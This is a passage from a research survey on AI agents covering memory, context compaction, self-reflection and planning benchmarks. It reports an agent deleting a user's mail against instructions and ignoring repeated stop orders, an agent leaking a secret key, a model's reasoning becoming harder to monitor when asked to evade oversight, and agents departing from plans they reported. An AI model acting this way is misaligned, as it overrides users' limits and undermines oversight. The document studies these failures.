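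The leading entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard finishes fewer than half the tasks but earns more than three quarters of the marks, because it averages about 60% on the tasks it doesn't finish. The leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with a binary score of only 31.4%, so small differences between systems mean little. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, leads on a related benchmark, Agents' Last Exam V1.1, with 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. That benchmark relies less on the screen and lets agents use code, files and APIs as well.

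The way the interface groups actions also affects these scores. *OSWorld 2.0* let some models send several actions at once, which raised Opus 4.7's binary score from 13.9% to 18.2% and halved the number of times it looked at the screen. Its partial score hardly changed, so the gain came from finishing more tasks.

Models also differed in which actions they used. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files or APIs, while Opus 4.7 split its work evenly between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 did well when a program had a structured interface, but less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Choosing an action space therefore only partly determines how a model works, because models differ in which of the available actions they tend to use. This evidence is weak because each model was run only once and the controls differed somewhat between models.

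Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, still lists clicking in the wrong place among the ways that current models fail, but it is no longer the main problem. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents mostly performed single actions well but lost track of requirements, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Wide access also made some oversights more serious. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret key in one of its files.

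Ten of the tasks come close to the causal test described earlier, because messages that arrive while the agent is working change what it should do. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each earned about 45% of the marks on these tasks, a little below their averages for the whole benchmark. The marks cover the entire task, not just the response to the message, so they only roughly measure adaptation. But agents often missed new information because they didn't check an inbox they could have opened. On the functional view, this counts as a failure of agency.

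## What memory adds, and where it fails

Checking an inbox helps an agent only if what it finds affects its later steps. Suppose the mailbox assistant discovers on Monday that its archive button deletes messages. It will avoid the button on Tuesday only if the harness has recorded this and shows the record to the model again. In twenty questions, one stored word was enough to make a chatbot stick to its object. It is less clear whether stored text can provide the same continuity over weeks of work, when there is far more to store.

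The record of Monday's discovery could be in any of five places:

| Place | How it affects the model on Tuesday | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running transcript | The harness sends the whole history again | The history outgrows the context window |
| Summary | It replaces the transcript when the window fills up | The summary omits the discovery |
| Searchable store | The harness or the model searches for relevant entries | The search misses it, or nobody searches |
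| Files the agent writes | The harness loads them, or the model opens them | The agent never wrote it down |
| The model's weights | Further training changes the model's behaviour | People can't easily read or correct it |

The first four are text, and only the last changes the model itself. *RPMem* (2026) tested a method close to the last, using trained parameters to store what earlier sessions revealed about a user. On PERMA, a test of preferences that users had mentioned in earlier sessions, this raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with giving the model either the full history or none of it, whichever worked better. On a second test the method scored only 40%, though ordinary further training did worse.

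### The memory stream

The best-known design for a searchable store is in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated town of 25 characters, all run by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Each character's observations go into its memory stream, a list of plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". The whole list doesn't fit into the context window. When the researchers gave the model a summary of the list, a café owner called Isabella answered a question about her passions with generalities about events and cleanliness. She talked about making people feel welcome and about her Valentine's Day party when they gave it a selection of relevant memories instead.

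To make the selection, the harness gives every memory a score:

**score = recency + importance + relevance**

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. For importance, the model rates each new memory from 1 to 10, and it gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The harness then rescales each measure so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1.

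Suppose Maria, another character, has only three memories, and someone asks about her plans for Valentine's Day. The figures here are invented, except for the ratings of 2 and 8. Arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking her crush Klaus to the party, 24 hours ago | 0.887 → 0.64 | 8 → 1 | 0.65 → 0.75 | 2.39 |
| Hearing about the party, 72 hours ago | 0.697 → 0 | 5 → 0.5 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.50 |
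| Tidying her room, 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

The harness adds the top-ranked memories to the prompt until no space is left. If the question were about Maria's morning, and relevance were 0.80 for tidying the room and 0.20 for the other two memories, tidying would rank first with 2.00 and asking Klaus second with 1.64. Recency counts from the last retrieval, so a memory that is retrieved often stays near the top, while one that has not been retrieved for a long time becomes a little harder to find. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

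Observations alone led to some poor inferences. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus chose a neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added reflections, general conclusions drawn from many memories (different from the self-reflection described earlier). When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, the harness gives the model the latest 100 memories and asks which three high-level questions they could answer. The harness then searches the stream with each question, and the model draws conclusions from the results, citing the supporting memories. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The harness stores these conclusions in the stream, so later reflections can build on them. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

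### Removing the components one by one

Park and colleagues then interviewed the characters after two days of game time, with some or all of their memories switched off. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the ranks into ratings similar to those in chess:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
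| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A crowdworker playing the character | 22.95 |
| No stored memories | 21.21 |

Observations made the largest difference, at 4.4 points, followed by reflections at 3.0 and plans at 1.2. The researchers removed the components in a fixed order, so we can't tell how much reflections would help without plans. They describe the gap between the best and worst versions as eight standard deviations, but those deviations measure uncertainty about each rating, not how much the answers varied in quality.

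Believable answers can also be inaccurate. A character called Tom was unsure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party, but sure that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there, because the search had retrieved his memory of the planned discussion but not of the party itself. Another character said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *The Wealth of Nations*, which the model had clearly learned in training rather than from events in the town. Seven of the twelve characters invited to the party stayed away, including four who expressed interest when asked but made no plan to go.

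### Notes and skills that the system writes itself

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gave the model more control over its context, borrowing from the way operating systems move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. The context window holds fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit through tool calls, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is about 70% full, the harness inserts a warning so the model can save anything important. When it is full, the harness removes many of the older messages and updates a running summary of everything removed. The original messages stay in a database, where the model can still search for the exact words.

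Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% when it could search the full text through MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, improved less, from 38.7% to 66.9%. Each session had about a dozen messages. At the researchers' estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five sessions come to roughly 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted easily into GPT-4's 8,192-token window. The summary was meant to imitate what happens in much longer conversations. The test is therefore good evidence that searching works better than relying on a summary, but it doesn't compare searching with reading the full text.

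A model that manages its own memory also has to search it at the right moment. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory blindness", in which a fact is in storage but nothing in the context window indicates that it exists. Many coding agents now keep notes in plain files that the user can read and correct, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md files. If the harness loads such a file at the start of every session, the model doesn't have to search for it.

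Stored text can also be programs. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. GPT-4 wrote a program for each task, and the harness ran it and returned the game's messages and any errors so that GPT-4 could revise it. Once a separate GPT-4 call confirmed that the program had succeeded, the harness added it to a skill library, indexed by a description of what it did. For later tasks, the harness retrieved the five most relevant programs, and new programs could build on old ones.

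The researchers then emptied the player's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it took 26 to 36 rounds on average and failed once. AutoGPT, another agent, failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four of twelve when it could use Voyager's library. Three attempts per task is a very small sample, but GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout, so if the gain is real, it came from the stored programs. This is close to Everitt's idea of a "proper agent", which adapts through its own experience.

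### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Simple recall of past conversations is now nearly solved. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) correctly answered 95.6% of the questions in LongMemEval, a standard test, and scored above 92% with each of eight underlying models.

Tasks that depend on earlier sessions are much harder. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, built 701 tasks with an average of seven linked parts, each in a separate session. For example, an agent might buy a television in one session and a stand that fits it in a later one. The table gives the average share of tasks completed with a small GPT-5-series model:

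| What the model had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The full history in its context window | 16% |
| One of five dedicated memory systems | 12–14% |
| One of four systems that search past text | 17–20% |

Dedicated memory systems did slightly worse than no memory system when the model could read the full history. Stored memory helped most on web research, where one part of a task could produce more than 120,000 tokens and the best search system completed 28% of tasks, compared with 6% for the full history. On group travel plans, every system's success rate rounded to zero. Memory can't be the only reason, because each part of these tasks required a 30-slot itinerary, which is hard to plan even with perfect recall. The models tested are also weaker than today's best.

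Studies differ on where memory fails. *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models, which answered 79% to 96% of questions correctly when given the right memories. When they had to create and find the memories themselves, open-weight models averaged 48% and proprietary ones 57%. The open-weight models had stored only about 15% of what they should have, which suggests that the problem starts with what the system stores. But Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, found that when 13 memory set-ups failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing. They conclude that systems mainly fail to use the evidence available to them.

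Both findings could be correct. *DyadMem*'s easier condition supplied the right memories directly, whereas a fact that has to be retrieved may never reach the model, or may arrive among a dozen irrelevant ones. Agents can also fail to act on a correct fact that is already in their context window. In a pilot experiment for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents based on GPT-4.1 mini failed in this way about half the time. That is a small and fairly old model, so current ones may well do better.

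### Longer histories and shorter summaries

Some models now accept a million tokens, so a designer could keep the whole transcript, but models tend to become less accurate as the input grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points for the median model and 26.5 for Llama 3.1 405B, while one model showed no decline. *FronTalk* (2026), which tested models on long conversations about building web pages, also found that the decline depends on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet could do better with less of the history in its context, while GPT-4o handled long inputs fairly well. Most models, including GPT-4o, had a separate problem with forgetting.

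The usual remedy is to shorten the history, as Codex does. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this context compaction. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) argues that an agent can safely lose its record of past events, such as yesterday's work on a program, but cannot safely lose any constraint on its behaviour. A summary may describe the task well but omit a sentence that forbids something.

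### Summer Yue's inbox

This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who described the incident on 23 February 2026. Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail. Yue's screenshots show three orders to stop, sent about a minute apart and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

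Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

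According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Yue had tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and later wrote that one might have remained. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new messages. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them to the model until it had finished a series of commands.

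SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". We can learn little from this answer about what was in the context window during the deletions, because Yue's question had just put the instruction back there. The agent also said it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule.

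In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, when it received a scripted message to continue, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%). It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. This supports Yue's explanation, though it can't prove what happened on the Mac mini.

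Wang and colleagues also placed 15 different constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the shortened versions kept 17% of them. The best systems kept about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, so a small test inbox could easily have given Yue false confidence. Many of the long histories were separate conversations joined together, which probably made an unrelated rule easier to drop. But even with real constraints from software bug reports, the systems kept at most 29%.

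The loss is avoidable. In one version, a small model read only the user's messages and kept a list of constraints, which the harness appended to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. On a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found violations in 87% of cases when compaction omitted the constraints and none when it kept them.

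### What the notes can carry

Stored text gives a system a kind of continuity that a persona alone lacks. Researchers could test this on the mailbox assistant by letting it discover the faulty button on Monday, copying the whole system, and deleting its note about the button from one copy. If only the copy with the note avoids the button on Tuesday, Monday's experience has changed its behaviour through the note. Experiments comparing Voyager with and without its library provide evidence of the same kind.

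But a character can have a memory too. The residents of the simulated town store what happens to them and act on it later, yet Park and colleagues compare them to animated Disney characters and deny that they have "genuine agency". A supporter of the simulator view can say that the notes only make the character more consistent. On the functional view, notes count towards agency if they record the results of the system's actions and change what it does next. By that standard, the residents with memories are closer to being agents than a persona that answers a single survey question, although their world is simulated.

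This continuity is also easy to move and edit, because the record stays in a file whichever model reads it next. AutoGPT benefited from skills it had not learned itself, and anyone who can change the mailbox assistant's file can remove Monday's discovery or add one that never happened.

A stored rule also constrains an agent less firmly than a limit in code. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even when the first message after compaction repeated the rule. Yue's agent may have saved its new rule correctly, but the rule can work only if the harness loads it and the model follows it. A harness that blocks every delete command until the user approves it would protect the inbox even if the model had lost all its instructions.

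## Whether self-reflection and planning work

Much of the text that a harness feeds back to an agent was written by the model itself, such as thoughts, criticisms of the last attempt and plans for the next few steps. This text may improve what the system does next, or it may only resemble reasoning. A phrase like "Wait, let me check that" can appear in either case, so researchers remove the reflection, or the feedback behind it, and see whether the results change.

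### Chain of thought

In a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For 17 × 24, it might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so more steps mean more computation, and each written result becomes input for the next step. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on language models and the rhetoric of self-correction, researchers have known since 2022 that models answer far better this way. The instruction "let's think step by step" can be enough, even without worked examples.

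According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, chain of thought began as a harness that outside researchers built for GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and in 2024 released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, whatever the prompt. Researchers call such systems reasoning models.

Writing out the steps doesn't by itself expose a mistake. If the model writes 17 × 4 = 78, the later steps use 78 unless something makes it recheck the multiplication.

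### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave agents a way to learn from failed attempts without any change to the model's weights:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator, which can be a program or another model call, decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it failed, a further model call receives the attempt and the verdict, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
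4. The harness stores the reflection, resets the task and adds the latest reflections (at most three) to the prompt for the next attempt.

In one run of a text game, the agent had to use a desk lamp to examine a mug. It reached desk 1, which held both, and took the mug. It then walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to use one there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

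The reflection changed the agent's behaviour, although the agent did not quite follow its recommendation and again took the mug first. The reflection was useful because it gave the agent the lamp's location from the first attempt.

The game was ALFWorld, which Yao and colleagues had used to test ReAct. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts when it used reflections. When it retried without them, it stopped improving after about six attempts and its final success rate was 22 percentage points lower. The game's only feedback on an attempt was whether the task was complete, and the harness ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

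For programming, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests of its own, the harness ran them, and the model reflected on any failures. This raised the share of correct programs on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 80% to 91%. Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in another language, Rust:

| Runs its own tests | Writes reflections | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
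| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection without tests made the programs worse. The agent couldn't determine whether a program was already correct, so it kept editing and damaged some that worked. Tests without reflection didn't help either, because the agent's repairs did not address the errors the tests found. Each gap in the table is only four programs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

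Reflexion also depended on the quality of the tests the model wrote for itself. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77%. The agent stopped as soon as its program passed its own tests, but 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

The method didn't help in every case. On 100 shopping requests in WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't useful. Starchat-beta, a much weaker model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without the method.

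### Revising without outside feedback

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens when a model has only its own judgement to go on. They had each model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again in the light of the review. In a comparison condition, the harness checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

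| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided revisions | Harness stops at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The last column can't be lower than the first, because the harness prevents the model from changing a correct answer. Even the large gain for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA could occur without any reflection. The questions have five options, so a system that picked an untried option at random each time the harness rejected its answer would correct half of its wrong answers within two retries and reach 87.9%.

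Unaided revision lowers accuracy when the model spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

**change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s**

GPT-4 answered 95.5% of GSM8K problems correctly before reviewing its answers. For the review to leave accuracy unchanged, the model would have had to be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The more accurate a model is at first, the more right answers an unreliable review can spoil. Huang and colleagues say the basic problem is that models cannot judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

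They also found two ways earlier studies had exaggerated the benefits. Some had given the model better instructions for the review than for the original question. On one writing task, putting those instructions in the first prompt gave a score of 81.8%, and revision then lowered it to 75.1%. Other studies had compared multiple calls to a model with a single call. On GSM8K, several copies of GPT-3.5 debating their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

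Huang and colleagues include Reflexion among the studies that relied on correct answers. That is fair for its question-answering experiment, in which the harness compared each attempt with the known answer, but not for its programming results, which used tests the model had written itself. A computer still ran those tests and checked whether each program produced the expected output. The Rust and arithmetic experiments therefore agree closely, since revision without such a check made results worse in both.

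The two papers are compatible despite their titles. A model can often use information about a failure to do better next time, but in 2023 it could not reliably get that information by rereading its own answer. *Artificial Epanorthosis* likewise counts self-correction as a real capability only when the model has something concrete to work from, such as a tool result or a retrieved fact.

### Training a model to check itself

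Since 2024, developers have also trained models to check their work within a single chain of thought. A well-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes how DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero. The company applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, described earlier, directly to a base model, without human examples of reasoning. A program compared each answer with a known one or ran the model's code.

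The specific algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same problem:

**advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards**

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempts +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely. If both correct attempts included a second calculation that revealed a mistake, second calculations will become more common, even though nobody asked for them.

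During this training, R1-Zero began to verify results, reconsider and try different strategies. The survey describes an "aha moment" when the model started to pause and re-evaluate its reasoning. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the full R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on selected examples.

The reward depends on the result, so it can also strengthen phrases that merely tend to appear in correct attempts. Several studies from 2025 suggest that much visible checking consists of such phrases. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks. After a model wrote a possible answer, its later reasoning mostly repeated or justified that answer and rarely overturned it. Training had improved the models' first answers but not their ability to correct them.

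*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found much the same. When DeepSeek-R1 kept checking after answering, it corrected only five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The models mostly checked whether something seemed right and seldom looked for the cause of an error. Prompting the models to reflect more fully on 62 answers they had failed to correct could improve the results.

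Models also seem to be worse at judging their own work than that of other models. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ succeeded in 44.1% of cases when judging another model's flawed reasoning, but in only 17.3% when judging its own. *RiddleBench* attributes the difference to the model's bias towards confirming its own reasoning. The problems in the second test may also have been harder for QwQ, because it had already got all of them wrong.

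These findings concern what models do after giving a first answer, or when judging finished reasoning. A model might still catch a wrong sum or abandon a poor approach before giving its first answer, and such corrections could partly explain why first answers improved. The models tested are also at least a year old, and developers have trained their successors much further.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports some indirect evidence that written reasoning still matters. When testers explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because it could solve problems with fewer written steps. On complex tasks, however, it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed. If the model didn't need the text to solve these tasks, it should have been able to omit or replace it without performing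 worse.

### A planning problem with four blocks

Planning is a stricter test of whether a model can direct its behaviour, because a program can check every step of a plan. A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions (Pre), which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and it adds some facts (Add) and deletes others (Del):

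**new state = (old state − Del) ∪ Add, if every fact in Pre holds in the old state**

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal is met. Nothing happens by chance, and the planner knows all the facts from the start.

The usual small example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top. The following problem is from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Block A is on B, D is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The table lists each stack from the bottom up:

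| Action | Stacks afterwards | In the hand |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | B–A, C–D | nothing |
| Take D off C | B–A, C | D |
| Put D on the table | B–A, C, D | nothing |
| Pick up C | B–A, D | C |
| Put C on A | B–A–C, D | nothing |

The first action requires that D is on C, that nothing is on D and that the hand is empty. It deletes those three facts and adds two, that the hand holds D and that nothing is on C. GPT-3's plan for this problem failed at its first step, which was to pick up A from the table, because A was on B.

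### Renaming the actions

In a later version of the paper, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks, and it solved 210. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 found a valid plan. When prompted to track the state after every action, a form of chain of thought, GPT-4 did barely better, solving 214.

They then renamed the actions and relations in the same problems. "Pick up" became "attack", taking one block off another became "feast", and "on" became "craves". The goal in the example above becomes "object c craves object a", and the correct plan starts with "feast object d from object c". The prompt still explained what every action required and did. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use the words' meanings, but GPT-4 solved only 1 of 600 problems.

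Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explains why the test used renaming. GPT-4 might have solved more of the ordinary problems than GPT-3 because it could search for plans, or because it was better at recalling similar text, and renaming makes recall less useful. Kambhampati, who worked on both studies, calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an older method that predicts a word from the few words before it.

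The result was strong evidence against planning in the models of that time. Training didn't remove the weakness. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained to plan scored 0% on Blocksworld problems with renamed actions, and tended to switch back to the ordinary actions partway through an answer. But people took the test only with the ordinary words, so we don't know how much new names like "attack" and "feast" would have confused them.

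An outside check also helped with planning. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed, ran its plans through the validation program VAL, and returned the errors to the model. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50. It solved only 5 of 50 when the words in the problems were renamed, so good feedback was not enough when the model interpreted the problem poorly.

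### From reasoning models to the level of classical planners

A week after OpenAI released a preview of o1, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran it on the same kind of test:

| System | Ordinary words | "Attack" and "feast" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best earlier model | 376 of 600 | 5 of 600 |
| o1-preview | 587 of 600 | 317 of 600 |
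| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |

The team also replaced the words with random strings, in case the earlier renamed problems were in the training data. The model still solved 224 of 600 problems, while earlier models had solved none. This is hard to explain as recall of similar text.

But o1-preview solved only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When given an impossible goal, such as a circular stack, it identified the problem as unsolvable in 27% of cases and usually wrote a full plan anyway. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost $42 per hundred problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) therefore recommends using reasoning models as a better but still fallible source of candidate plans, which a separate program should verify.

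Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test, which they later extended to newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, such as moving blocks, operating lifts and delivering goods. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan:

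| System | Problems solved | With random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains, because Gemini did better in four and worse in the other four. In Rovers, which is about managing resources, Gemini solved 16 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

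Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems after renaming. In its reasoning, it often identified a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, which may have let it use what it had learned in training. Recognition can't explain the whole result, because Gemini never identified four of the domains and solved only seven fewer problems across them. It wrote far more reasoning for the renamed problems, sometimes up to the limit of about 65,000 tokens.

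The renaming test had been the best argument that language models only imitate plans, but on these results it no longer supports that conclusion for the strongest models. A planner is still the better choice for a problem already written in formal terms. It typically needs seconds on a single processor, while a language model uses orders of magnitude more energy and can't guarantee a valid plan. Planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

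### Planning without instructions

In a classical planning problem, the prompt lists every action and its effects, but people often have to find out how something works before they can plan. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with a set of unfamiliar games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. No text explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and then carry out a plan over several levels. The foundation's prompt does tell the model to win, so the model has a reason to look for the goal.

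The score depends on the number of actions. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

**score = min(1.15, h / a)²**

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system scores 25% for taking 20 actions and 1% for taking 100. Blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%. The foundation calls every game solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried it completed all its levels.

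When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra reached the 99.9% reported earlier, but in a different harness from the foundation's standard one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and shortens long histories.

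The choice of harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each move. In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning-effort setting. In the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". That harness also handled long histories better, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from each change.

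With its reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its visible notes recorded rules, positions and plans in shorthand, such as the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a puzzle with adjustable parts. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs to search for solutions, and one to compare its predictions with what it observed.

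To get these results, the model had to discover the games' rules and then act on them efficiently, which is hard to explain if it only writes text that sounds like planning. ARC Prize does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence. The games are closed worlds in which the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so they leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult.

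### Stated plans and actual conduct

Even if a model can plan, an agent that uses it may not follow the plans it writes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real developers. Most of the sessions used Claude Code. The harness logged all 355,942 tool calls, so the researchers had a record of the agents' actions that the model had not written.

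They sorted planned steps, tool calls and statements in the final report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far each session departed from its plan:

**divergence = 1 − (longest run of planned steps that also occurs, in order, in the log) / (number of planned steps)**

Steps still match if the agent takes other actions between them. If the plan is to read, edit and run tests, and the agent reads and edits but never runs the tests, two of the three steps match and the divergence is 1/3. The average divergence across 2,646 sessions with a usable plan was 0.36.

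On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps, though the true figure could be higher or lower. The measure misses some abandoned steps because it counts a planned edit to one file as done if the agent edited a different file. It may also overcount, because the model that extracted the plans sometimes listed steps that the agent had never proposed. These made up about a fifth of the extracted steps in a hand-checked sample.

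An agent that finds the bug somewhere unexpected should change its plan, so an abandoned step isn't necessarily a mistake. Developers were no more likely to modify an agent's code later if the agent had departed further from its plan. The study can't show how much the plans guided the agents, because it didn't compare them with agents that wrote no plan.

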